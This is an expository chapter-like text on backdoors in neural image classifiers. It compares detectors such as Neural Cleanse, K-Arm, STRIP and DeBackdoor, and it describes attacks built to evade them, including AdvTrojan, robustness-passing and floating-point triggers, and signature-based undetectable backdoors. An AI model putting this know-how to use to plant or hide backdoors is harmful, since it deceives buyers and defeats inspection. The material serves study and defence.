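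Jin and colleagues tested the detectors on four backdoored models: one for digits, one for traffic signs and two for faces. The trigger was either a small square or a watermark across the whole image. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious input above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The first number in each cell is for adversarial examples and the second is for triggered inputs.

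| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, square | Faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.849 / 0.808 |
| Activity across layers | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.945 / 0.957 |
| Kernel density | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.780 / 0.709 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.829 / 0.877 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

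According to the paper's abstract, the detectors were more accurate against backdoors than against adversarial examples. That holds in ten of the sixteen comparisons. One was a tie, and in the other five, including three of the four tests of model mutation, the detectors did worse on triggered inputs. The watermark was the hardest trigger to detect, probably because it covers the whole image.

Blurring an image, reducing its number of colours, or taking a majority vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies can undo the effect of an adversarial perturbation. Jin and colleagues found that none of these other defences stopped backdoor triggers from working.

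However, all four detectors test individual inputs rather than the model itself. A buyer could run them on 10,000 clean test photographs, get normal scores and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. The detectors help only once someone submits an input with the trigger, when the model is already in service and under attack. They can still block that input if the system can tolerate a delay of up to half a second per image. But such inputs may be very rare. If one photograph in a million carries the trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean photographs raises about 10,000 false alarms for every photograph with the trigger.

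*NCCR* (2025) found the same differences using a newer measure of how stable a model's answer is when the input changes. Adversarial examples are unstable because they lie close to the decision boundary. Triggered inputs become unstable only when the change is large enough to destroy the trigger, so the method needs much stronger perturbations to detect them. The detector is usually trained on adversarial examples generated in advance, but this approach can't be used for backdoors because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't generate triggered inputs.

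A defender may be able to look for a backdoor without waiting for a triggered input. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier findings that adversarial attacks on clean images push a backdoored model towards the backdoor's target class unusually often. A defender could therefore attack a set of clean images and count how often each wrong class comes up, although a model without a backdoor can also naturally favour one class. The paper also cites evidence that attacks on triggered images often restore the original class but take many more steps. Its own experiments allowed 15 steps for triggered images and 5 for clean ones.

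### Backdoors that pass robustness tests

Counting the wrong classes works only if an adversarial attack is drawn towards the backdoor, and whoever plants the backdoor can prevent that. In *Hiding Needles in a Haystack* (2022), Berta, Danner and colleagues built backdoored models that pass tests of robustness to small changes in the input.

A typical robustness test allows each colour value in an image to change by at most 8 steps out of 255 and checks whether any such change fools the model. This test probably won't find the yellow note on a stop sign, because the note changes a few pixels by far more than that. Berta and colleagues made the problem harder for the defender by using a trigger that stays within the limit. They hid a pattern in each image, too faint for people to see, and attached a small network that changes the classifier's answer when it detects the pattern.

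The most practical robustness tests run strong adversarial attacks and treat the model as robust where the attacks fail. Many of these attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Berta and colleagues designed the extra network to have no effect on the output or its gradient until the hidden pattern is almost complete. The gradient therefore can't guide an attack that starts from a clean image toward the pattern.

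The researchers added the backdoor to some of the most robust classifiers then available for CIFAR-10. One of them had 87.5% accuracy on clean images. Under four standard attacks, its accuracy fell to between 64.0% and 68.8%, and the versions with and without the backdoor never differed by more than 0.03 percentage points. None of these attacks activated the backdoor, and neither did 100 million randomly altered images. When the images contained the hidden pattern that activates the backdoor, the backdoored version classified only 1.5% correctly, compared with 87.2% for the unmodified version. The setup ruled out inspecting the architecture, where a reviewer might have noticed the extra network.

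Complete verifiers try to prove mathematically that no change within the limit alters the answer. According to Berta and colleagues, this was still infeasible for networks of realistic size. The proof also has to account for the arithmetic the computer actually performs. Computers round their results, so the order of operations can matter. In standard double precision, (1 + 10^17) − 10^17 gives 0, while 1 + (10^17 − 10^17) gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no safety guarantee for a network from an untrusted source.

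*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructed networks with backdoors triggered by properties of the computer running them, such as its numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers, rather than by the input. Leading verifiers whose proofs are meant to be sound gave wrong results for these networks. A model with such a backdoor could behave correctly on the machine where the buyer tests it and differently on the one where it is deployed.

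### An attack that needs a trigger and a perturbation

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) presented AdvTrojan, a backdoor whose trigger switches off the model's resistance to adversarial examples. The model still answers correctly when an image contains only the trigger. It resists an adversarial perturbation alone about as well as an adversarially trained model does, but fails when the image contains both.

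On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model correctly classified 89.3% of clean images, 39.8% of perturbed images and 0.3% of perturbed images that also contained the trigger. On handwritten digits, the figures were 99.1%, 90.8% and 1.3%. Someone testing robustness would see only the first two figures and could reasonably conclude that the supplier had taken care to protect the model. Liu and colleagues call this "fake robustness".

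Backdoor detectors also performed poorly against AdvTrojan. Many search for a pattern that changes the model's answer by itself, which AdvTrojan's trigger doesn't do. Liu and colleagues also tried STRIP, which mixes an input with clean images and flags it if the answer hardly varies. With the threshold set to flag 2% of clean inputs by mistake, STRIP missed 80% of the AdvTrojan inputs on digits and all of them on CIFAR-10. Its developers had reported miss rates of 1.1% and 0% for ordinary backdoors. Pang and colleagues had suggested combining STRIP with a search for the trigger, but the combination missed every AdvTrojan input on all three datasets where Liu and colleagues tested it.

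This concealment takes away some of a backdoor's convenience. A yellow note works on any stop sign, but AdvTrojan needs a new perturbation for each image, although the attacker can compute it on a separate model. The attacker also has less control over which wrong answer the model gives. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen class 52% to 87% of the time, depending on the class, and on digits 10% to 72% of the time. In a test with larger photographs, the backdoored model classified only 40.7% of clean images correctly, so a buyer might have rejected it after an ordinary accuracy test.

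Each of these checks gives false assurance to a buyer who thinks it covers more than it does. A robustness test covers small changes that its search can find, and a trigger search covers patterns that work without any other change. An attack that meets neither condition can escape both checks, and AdvTrojan was designed to do this.

Adversarial examples and backdoors both put an image on the wrong side of a decision boundary, but the defender gets different evidence of them at different times. Before a model goes into use, the defender can study adversarial examples but has no triggered inputs. Once the model is running, a triggered input can be easier to recognise than an adversarial one, but the first one the defender sees may be the one that does the damage.

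## Neural Cleanse and the computing cost of defences

Before a model is deployed, a defender has no triggered inputs to study but can try to construct one. In trigger inversion, an optimisation algorithm searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer on almost any image. The best-known trigger-inversion detector is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It detected every backdoored model in its first tests, but it must search separately for each class the model can output, which took up to 17 days for models with thousands of classes.

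The developers of Neural Cleanse first tried checks that needed less computation. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), written by one of the developers, describes two that failed. One check removed the neurons that were least active on clean images. In a traffic sign model, removing 78.1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut clean accuracy to 60.4%, but the trigger still worked more than 82% of the time. The neurons behind the backdoor evidently also helped to classify ordinary signs.

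The other check looked for the weights in the last layer that further training on clean images would change most. In a digit model, most of these weights led to the backdoor's target class, which revealed the backdoor. In the traffic sign model, they led to other classes, because the trigger worked by lowering those classes' scores instead of raising the target's.

### How the search works

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by estimating, for each class, the smallest change that makes the model assign images of all other classes to it, then checking whether one class needs a far smaller change than the rest. A change the size of a sticky note is enough to make a model with a sticky-note backdoor classify every sign as "speed limit 80", whereas a clean model needs a large change to the image.

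The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class y, the algorithm looks for a pattern d, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. The altered image is

(1 − m)·x + m·d.

Where m is 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between let the algorithm change the mask gradually. If f is the suspect model, the algorithm then minimises

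loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·d)) + λ|m|

over the clean images x. The loss is small when the model assigns the altered images to y. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so an opaque square of four by four pixels has size 16. The number λ sets the penalty for a large mask, and Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

At each step, the algorithm runs a batch of altered images through the model, computes how changing each value of m and d would affect the sum, and adjusts those values slightly. The model's weights stay fixed.

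Once every class has a mask, Neural Cleanse looks for one that is abnormally small. It takes the median mask size, measures how far each mask lies from that median, and takes the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is

distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose seven classes have masks of size 15, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 100. The median is 80, the distances from it are 65, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The class with the smallest mask has an index of 65/(1.4826 × 10), or about 4.4, so Neural Cleanse flags it. The median works better here than the mean, which the smallest mask would lower.

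### First detection results

Yao tested Neural Cleanse on four models with BadNets-style backdoors, whose trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. Two more models came from the developers of TrojanNN and had triggers covering 7%. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts scored below 2.

| Model | Classes | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the mask found |
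|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, TrojanNN square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, TrojanNN watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four BadNets-style models, the pattern the search found was in the same place as the attacker's square. In the TrojanNN models, it was in a different place from the attacker's trigger, looked different and was much smaller. The search can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger.

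In the YouTube model, Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoored class but also 23 classes without a backdoor. Some false alarms are likely among 1,283 classes. If the mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or about 29, would fall below the threshold by chance. Yao argues that these false alarms matter little, because the flagged classes are unusually easy to reach and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

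The repair uses the pattern from the search. Yao took a sample of a tenth of the original training images (all of them for PubFig, which had few), added the pattern to a fifth of the sample without changing the labels, and trained the model on this set once. This cut the attack success rate from over 97% to at most 6.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.6 points. Retraining on clean images alone left the success rate above 93% in the four BadNets-style models. A defender without suitable training images can't use this repair.

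### Counting forward and backward passes

The cost of the search is easy to estimate. A forward pass runs the model once on an input, and a backward pass computes how the output would change with the input or the weights. With K classes, S steps for each class and B images in each step, the search takes

K × S × B

forward passes and as many backward passes. Take a classifier with 1,000 classes and suppose, purely for illustration, that each search takes 1,000 steps with 32 images. That makes 32 million forward and 32 million backward passes. An ordinary accuracy test on 50,000 photographs takes 50,000 forward passes and no backward ones. If a backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass, the search costs nearly 1,300 times as much as the accuracy test.

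The search still takes less computation than training. Going through a million photographs 90 times in training, also an illustrative figure, takes 90 million forward and backward passes, almost three times as many as the search. But a buyer who paid someone else to train the model because they lacked the computers may not have enough computing power for the search either.

The formula assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. If the trigger affects only stop signs, a search that includes all the other signs may not find a small trigger, because no small pattern changes how the model classifies all of them. The defender then has to search every pair of source class and target class, which multiplies the number of searches by up to K − 1. In the example, the total rises from 32 million to about 32 billion, more than 350 times the computation needed to train the model.

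In Yao's measurements, the search on the YouTube model took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. The 17 days were for the larger models with 2,622 classes, or about nine minutes per class. If each pair of classes in the YouTube model took as long as a single class did, searching all the pairs would take about 278 days. The searches don't depend on each other, so several processors can share the work, but this shortens the wait without reducing the total computing.

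Neural Cleanse has a shortcut for models with many classes. For each class, the search usually finds a rough mask within a few iterations, and later iterations refine it. The shortcut runs all the searches until the list of the 100 smallest masks becomes fairly stable. It then completes the search for those 100 classes and for another 100 chosen at random, which show what a normal mask looks like. On the YouTube model, this took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and gave almost the same anomaly index. It wrongly flagged nine classes instead of 23.

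### K-Arm: deciding which search to continue

The shortcut fails if the target class still has a large mask when the defender draws up the list. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that this happens often in models from TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor detectors. In one round, Neural Cleanse with early selection correctly classified only 51% of the models as clean or backdoored, about as many as guessing would.

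K-Arm keeps changing its mind about which searches deserve more time. The name comes from a classic problem in which a gambler chooses between several slot machines, or arms, while still learning how much each pays. Here each arm is one search, for a target class or for a pair of classes. K-Arm first gives every search two short rounds. In each later round, it continues the search with the highest score

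(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size.

The paper prints the difference in the first term the other way round, but its explanation makes clear that shrinking should raise the score. The first term gives higher scores to masks that are shrinking quickly and matters most early on, when masks are large. The second gives higher scores to masks that are already small, and β balances the two. About 30% of the time, K-Arm picks a search at random instead, so that a target class whose search starts poorly can still be explored further.

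After the first two rounds, the target class had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of a sample of backdoored models. The share eventually rose to about 90%. In the remaining models, the target class never had the smallest mask.

Even two rounds take a lot of computation when there are a million pairs of classes, so K-Arm can drop unpromising searches before it starts. A model trained on mislabelled stop signs learns to connect the target class with features of stop signs as well as with the trigger. The target's score therefore tends to be fairly high on clean images too. K-Arm keeps a target class only if the class ranks in the top quarter of scores on at least 65% of the clean images, or 90% when K-Arm is searching for a trigger with a single source class. This takes only forward passes, and on ImageNet it reduced 1,000 target classes to 20.

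Finally, K-Arm accounts for classes that naturally resemble each other, such as two warning signs. A small mark may turn one sign into the other without any backdoor, but a similarly small mark then usually works in the opposite direction. A planted trigger tends to work in one direction only, so K-Arm searches both ways and favours pairs of classes where the two marks differ greatly in size.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods, including ABS, on ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes. ABS stimulates individual neurons and searches for a trigger only at those where this changes the classifier's answer.

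| Method | Trigger for all classes: accuracy and time per model | Trigger for one source class: accuracy and time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71%, 61 hours | Unfinished after more than 11 days |
| Neural Cleanse, early selection | 64%, 12 hours | 54%, 48 hours |
| ABS | 100%, 1.4 hours | 100%, 108 hours |
| K-Arm | 88%, 5 hours | 85%, 24 hours |
| K-Arm, pre-screening | 100%, 4 minutes | 85%, 33 minutes |
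| K-Arm, pre-screening and search in both directions | Not tested | 100%, 67 minutes |

These accuracies come from only 14 models in one column and 13 in the other, so a score of 100% is weaker evidence than it seems. The differences in time are too large to be due to chance. For triggers that work on all classes, K-Arm with pre-screening took about a thousandth of the time that Neural Cleanse did. It was also more accurate, partly because an exhaustive search like Neural Cleanse's finds many small natural patterns that look like triggers.

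An attacker can try to evade pre-screening by training a model to keep the target label's score low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tested this on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. K-Arm detected 70% of them under moderate training pressure and 40% under strong pressure, but their accuracy on clean images fell from 80.0% to 71.4% and 65.5% respectively. A model that evades K-Arm in this way may therefore fail the buyer's ordinary accuracy test.

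### Triggers that need a large mask, or several

Both detectors depend on the trigger being small, and an attacker can use a bigger one. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Yao found that Neural Cleanse stopped working once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. On the YouTube faces it still detected triggers covering 39% of the image, because making a model without a backdoor mistake one face for any of 1,282 others takes an even larger change. A person would notice such a square, but a large trigger can also be inconspicuous, such as a faint pattern blended into the whole photograph, a colour filter or a slight warping of the image.

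*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on several such triggers, taking most of the figures for older methods from an earlier paper. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse caught 90% of the models with a patch that worked on every class and 70% of those with a blended pattern. It caught only 13% of those with a colour filter and 7% of those with a patch that worked on a single source class. It also flagged 5% of clean models in those last two tests, so it flagged models with the single-class patch barely more often than clean ones. Shen and colleagues excluded filters and other large triggers from K-Arm's intended scope.

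An attacker can also undermine the comparison between classes by planting backdoors that target many of them, because small masks then become normal and none stands out. In the traffic sign model, Neural Cleanse became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still found every trigger, so a defender could have recognised them by looking at the patterns.

When several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. Yao planted nine triggers for one class, each a white square in a different position. Three rounds of searching and repairing brought the success rate of all nine below 5%, but required three times as much computation as a single round.

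Some triggers change with every image, so no fixed mask reproduces them exactly. K-Arm's pre-screening still identified the target class in all eight models that Shen and colleagues backdoored with such triggers, because that class's score was unusually high even on clean images.

### Where other defences spend their computing time

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples instead of a trigger. Activation clustering runs the data through a network trained on them and records the activity of its last layer. It then divides the examples into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures, another filter, looks for outliers in the direction in which this internal activity varies most across examples. Each filter takes about one forward pass per example, plus some statistics, so filtering a million images takes about a sixtieth of the computing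 in the illustrative trigger search. But if the filter finds suspicious examples, the developer has to retrain the network without them, which takes more computing than the search would have.

This approach requires access to all the training data, and it can leave enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to survive. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, the attack success rate after the spectral signatures defence averaged 41% when 0.5% of the data were poisoned and 95% when 20% were.

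A defender without the training data can learn from other models what a backdoored one looks like. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models with many different triggers. A small classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on ten inputs. Training also adjusts those inputs to make the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible. To judge a new model, the defender runs it on the ten inputs and passes the outputs to the classifier.

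The final check needs ten forward passes and no access to the weights, but the defender first had to train 4,096 reference models. These were small, and the defender trained them on 2% of the original data, while the attacker used 50%. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training all of them would take about as long as training 160 models like the attacker's. The reference models can be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones had only 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under examination.

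Meta Neural Trojan Detection reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.92 in eight of nine tests on images, speech and electricity data, and 0.89 in the ninth, on film reviews. However, the backdoors in its reference models must resemble those it has to detect. Popovic and colleagues found that it did worse on models from a public competition, whose backdoors differed from those it was trained on. Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with ULP, another detector that learns from reference models. After training on 500 of them, ULP took only 0.1 seconds per model, but its ROC-AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.91 for K-Arm, which took 290 seconds.

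STRIP, which checks whether the model's answer varies when an input is mixed with clean images, puts off the cost until the model is in use. It measures the variation by the entropy

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i),

where p(i) is the probability the model gives to class i. A clean stop sign mixed with other pictures produces uncertain and varied answers, so H is high. If a trigger dominates the image, the model keeps giving the target class and H stays low. STRIP only has to query the model, so it works without the weights or the training data.

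If STRIP mixes each input with 100 clean images, every classification takes 100 extra forward passes. After about 640,000 inputs, it has used as much computing as the illustrative trigger search, and the total keeps growing. A camera system that classifies ten signs a second would reach that number in 18 hours. STRIP also misses triggers that depend on the source class, because mixing in another picture can hide the features the trigger relies on. In the comparison by Popovic and colleagues, it caught 97% of ordinary patches on traffic signs but only 10% of patches that worked on a single class.

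Certification is meant to give a proof instead of a detection rate. Shen and colleagues cite a 2020 method that uses randomised smoothing. In the general approach, the defender trains many models, each on a copy of the training data with different random noise, and combines their predictions on each input by vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no poisoning and trigger below a certain total size could have changed the result. With 1,000 models, an illustrative number, the defender needs 1,000 training runs and then 1,000 forward passes for every input. The defender must also control the training, so certification can't help a buyer who receives finished weights. The guarantee doesn't cover large triggers. Adding more noise would protect against larger changes but make clean images harder to classify.

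### What recent evaluations measured

Only about 5% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed reported how long the defence took to run. The review's own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. This total excludes runs that timed out and all runs of two trigger searches, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn.

Three defences did not finish within ten hours in some experiments. On ImageNet, several runs were unfinished after 24 hours, and others failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Some defences also took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, which would slow down a buyer who checks many models and expects most of them to be clean.

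Success on small images did not reliably predict success on large ones. PDB, which intervenes during training, kept about 99% accuracy on MNIST and lowered the attack success rate to under 10%, but failed completely on ImageNet. Metasift, which works on the data before training, did best on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and brought the attack success rate close to zero. But on CIFAR-100 it left accuracy at 12.6% even without an attack. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this may have understated what some defences could achieve. A buyer who doesn't know the attack, though, would have little basis for choosing better settings.

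Neural Cleanse's results also depend on the test. On CIFAR-10 models backdoored with small patches, *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, whereas the comparison in *DeBackdoor* reports that it caught 90% of patched models with no false alarms. The two tests used different models and triggers, and probably different implementations. When Abad and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on sets of ten poisoned models, the detectors generally caught BadNets triggers but missed Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels.

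Only about 58% of the papers in the review tested their defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. The other papers reported detection rates for attackers who did not try to evade the defence. Blind trials, in which the testers do not reveal which models have backdoors, give researchers less freedom to choose a favourable test.

### DeBackdoor: searching without the weights

DeBackdoor is for a buyer with less access than Neural Cleanse requires. The buyer can query one finished model and has a few clean images, but has no weights, training data or reference models, and wants to check the model for backdoors before using it. Popovic and colleagues list two earlier detectors that work under these conditions, and both assume that the trigger is a patch that affects all classes.

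Without the model's weights, the defender can't compute which pixel changes would improve a candidate trigger. DeBackdoor instead uses simulated annealing, which changes the trigger at random and keeps every change that makes it work better. To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger, it also keeps some changes that make it work worse, often early in the search and less often later.

The attack success rate itself would be a poor guide for such small changes, because it moves only when an image switches class. For each image, DeBackdoor therefore takes the difference δ between the target's probability and the highest probability of any other class, and averages

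1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

over all the images. Here λ controls how sharply the score reacts to δ. The score rises whenever a change brings images closer to the target, even if none of them has switched yet.

A search with 10,000 steps and 32 images takes about 320,000 forward passes for each class. A model with 1,000 classes would need 320 million passes, five times the computing in the illustrative search with weights. The measured times are modest because the models were small and had few classes. On one graphics processor, a search for a patch took 66 seconds per class for a CIFAR-10 model and 60 seconds for a traffic sign model.

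DeBackdoor also has to be told which kinds of trigger to look for, and it searches for each kind separately. Searching the traffic sign model for patches, blended patterns, warping and faint noise took about 129 seconds per class in total, or 92 minutes for all 43 classes. Finding a trigger that works only on one source class again requires a search over pairs of source and target classes.

DeBackdoor was very good at detecting the kinds of trigger it searched for. It perfectly separated clean models from those with blended patterns and from those with patches, except on MNIST, where the ROC-AUC was 0.9. The MNIST patches covered up to 10 by 10 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, so a patch could turn one digit into another even in a clean model. DeBackdoor also did less well on some traffic sign backdoors limited to one source class, detecting 76% of those with a blended pattern and 74% of those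 with a filter.

Even when a detector has a perfect ROC-AUC, the buyer of a single model must still choose a threshold. Popovic and colleagues used a score of 95% to identify warping triggers. But for one version of the faint-noise attack on traffic signs, the backdoored models averaged 59.3%. They still ranked above the clean models, which averaged 10.2%, but a 95% threshold would probably have missed most of them. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss a new attack until someone adds a description of it.

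### One-off and recurring costs

The table uses the illustrative figures from above: 1,000 classes, 100 mixtures for STRIP and 1,000 voters for randomised smoothing.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Main computing cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean images | 32 million forward and backward passes | Once per version of the model |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | Weights and clean images | Searches for about 20 of the 1,000 classes | Once per version of the model |
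| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The training data and a network trained on them | One forward pass per example, plus retraining if the filter finds something | Once per collection of data |
| Meta Neural Trojan Detection | Clean data, means to train models, and queries | 4,096 reference models, then 10 forward passes | Reference models once per task, queries once per model |
| DeBackdoor | Queries, clean images and a list of trigger types | 320,000 forward passes per class and trigger type | Once per version of the model |
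| STRIP | Queries and clean images | 100 forward passes | For every input |
| Randomised smoothing | Training data and control over training | 1,000 training runs, then 1,000 forward passes | Training once per version, votes for every input |

The buyer has to repeat the search whenever the model changes, because the old result doesn't cover the new version. If a supplier sends new weights every month, the buyer has to run the search every month.

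A thorough search takes little time on a model with few classes. At Yao's 14.6 seconds per class, ten classes take less than two and a half minutes and all 90 pairs take 22 minutes, so there is little reason to skip the pairs. With 43 classes, the pairs take about seven hours, which is still easily practical for a car manufacturer about to install a sign classifier in thousands of vehicles. The formula doesn't carry over directly to language models, which produce text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so scanners for them have to narrow the search in other ways.

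Filtering the data makes sense for a developer who will train a model anyway and mainly worries about crude poisoning by an outside contributor. Reference models suit an organisation that receives many models for the same task. A repository could use the same 4,096 small reference models to check 10,000 digit classifiers, while a buyer would have to train all 4,096 to check just one.

STRIP is practical where inputs are few and a short delay does no harm. At an entrance where a camera checks 5,000 faces a day, STRIP would take about four months to use as much computing as the illustrative trigger search. The system could also refer a suspicious case to a guard instead of rejecting the person. When a car approaches a junction, there is much less time and no guard to check a suspicious input, so the manufacturer has more reason to run a trigger search before the model goes on the road.

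## A backdoor built on digital signatures: proof that detection can be infeasible

Neural Cleanse and later trigger searches miss some backdoors, but a better search might find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some backdoors, no detector can succeed in a reasonable time. The proofs depend on unproven assumptions that much of modern cryptography also depends on.

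In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few inconspicuous details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

The yellow note works on every stop sign, but the trigger for this backdoor can be different for each input, because an algorithm computes it from the application and the key. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that works on almost any image, and this kind of backdoor doesn't have to have one.

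### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an inspector receives either an honestly trained model or the attacker's and has to decide which it is. Let A be the inspector's algorithm, which outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. As before, f is the honest model and g the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(g) = 1] − Pr[A(f) = 1]|

is negligible. A detector that flags 90% of the backdoored models then also flags almost 90% of the honest ones. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability.

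"Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A difference is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other fixed power of n. An inspector with unlimited time might still find the backdoor, for instance by trying every key, but lengthening the key quickly makes that infeasible.

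A backdoor that meets this definition also passes any accuracy test, because measuring accuracy is an efficient algorithm, and a failed test would tell the two models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues give one construction that defeats black-box inspectors, who can only query the model, and another that defeats white-box inspectors, who can also read its architecture and weights.

### Triggers that only the key holder can make

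The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to let customers check that an update is genuine. The signer uses a secret signing key to turn a message into a signature, a string of bits that depends on the whole message. The signer also publishes a verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature fits a message. Producing a valid signature without the signing key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signatures on messages they chose. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

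The attacker divides each input into three parts. Most of the data is in w, a single bit y states the answer the attacker wants, and σ has room for a signature of n bits. The backdoored model is

g(w, y, σ) = the answer that y specifies, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and

g(w, y, σ) = f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the key holder sets y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. One widely used kind of signature has 512 bits. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the signature would fit into the lowest bit of one sixth of those values, where nobody would see it.

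Suppose a defender finds an input on which g and f give different answers. That input must contain a valid signature, because the two models agree on everything else. The defender has no signing key, so they must have forged the signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input. An inspector who can only query the model therefore gets the same answers from g as from f and has no evidence of a backdoor.

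An attacker can add this backdoor to any classifier f without its training data. It works even against a buyer who has the honest model for comparison. A defender with the weights can't find a trigger, because the weights contain only the verification key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Neither querying the model, as DeBackdoor does, nor following its gradients, as Neural Cleanse does, would find a working trigger in feasible time.

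A reviewer may still find the attack in the weights by recognising the part of the network that checks signatures. The BadNets buyer, who specified the architecture, would probably notice an added part. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature checks that fit into a four-layer network and look more like ordinary computation, but they don't prove that a white-box inspection would miss them.

Signatures also stop other people from using the backdoor, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Even a rival who collects a thousand altered loan applications can't produce another one, whereas anyone who sees a yellow note on a stop sign can copy it.

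Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor either. Ordinary inputs never activate the signature check, so in most natural versions of the construction, the gradient for its weights is zero and training doesn't change them. The paper also shows how an attacker can protect a whole network from fine-tuning by combining three copies of it with a unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy and can't change the vote, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent does nothing. The proof assumes units that output only 0 or 1, and it doesn't cover other repairs, such as removing neurons or retraining from new random weights. A user might also become suspicious of a network that fine-tuning doesn't change at all.

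### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that is simpler than a modern deep network. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. Training sets only the output weights w(i). For an input x, the classifier outputs the sign of

Σ w(i) cos(2π(g(i)·x + b(i))).

Here g(i) is a list of random numbers, one for each entry of x, and b(i) is a random offset. The product g(i)·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

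An honest developer draws the numbers in g(i) from a normal distribution. The attacker first chooses a secret list s, the backdoor key, then draws each g(i) from a distribution that looks normal but makes g(i)·s almost exactly a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. If g(i)·s is 3.5, the cosine moves on by three and a half turns. The three full turns have no effect, and the half turn reverses its sign. This happens in every hidden unit at once, so the whole sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. (The proof assumes that no input lies extremely close to the decision boundary.)

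In this scenario the inspector has the architecture, all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the supplier used. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and controls only the random numbers. Filters such as spectral signatures find nothing because there are no poisoned examples.

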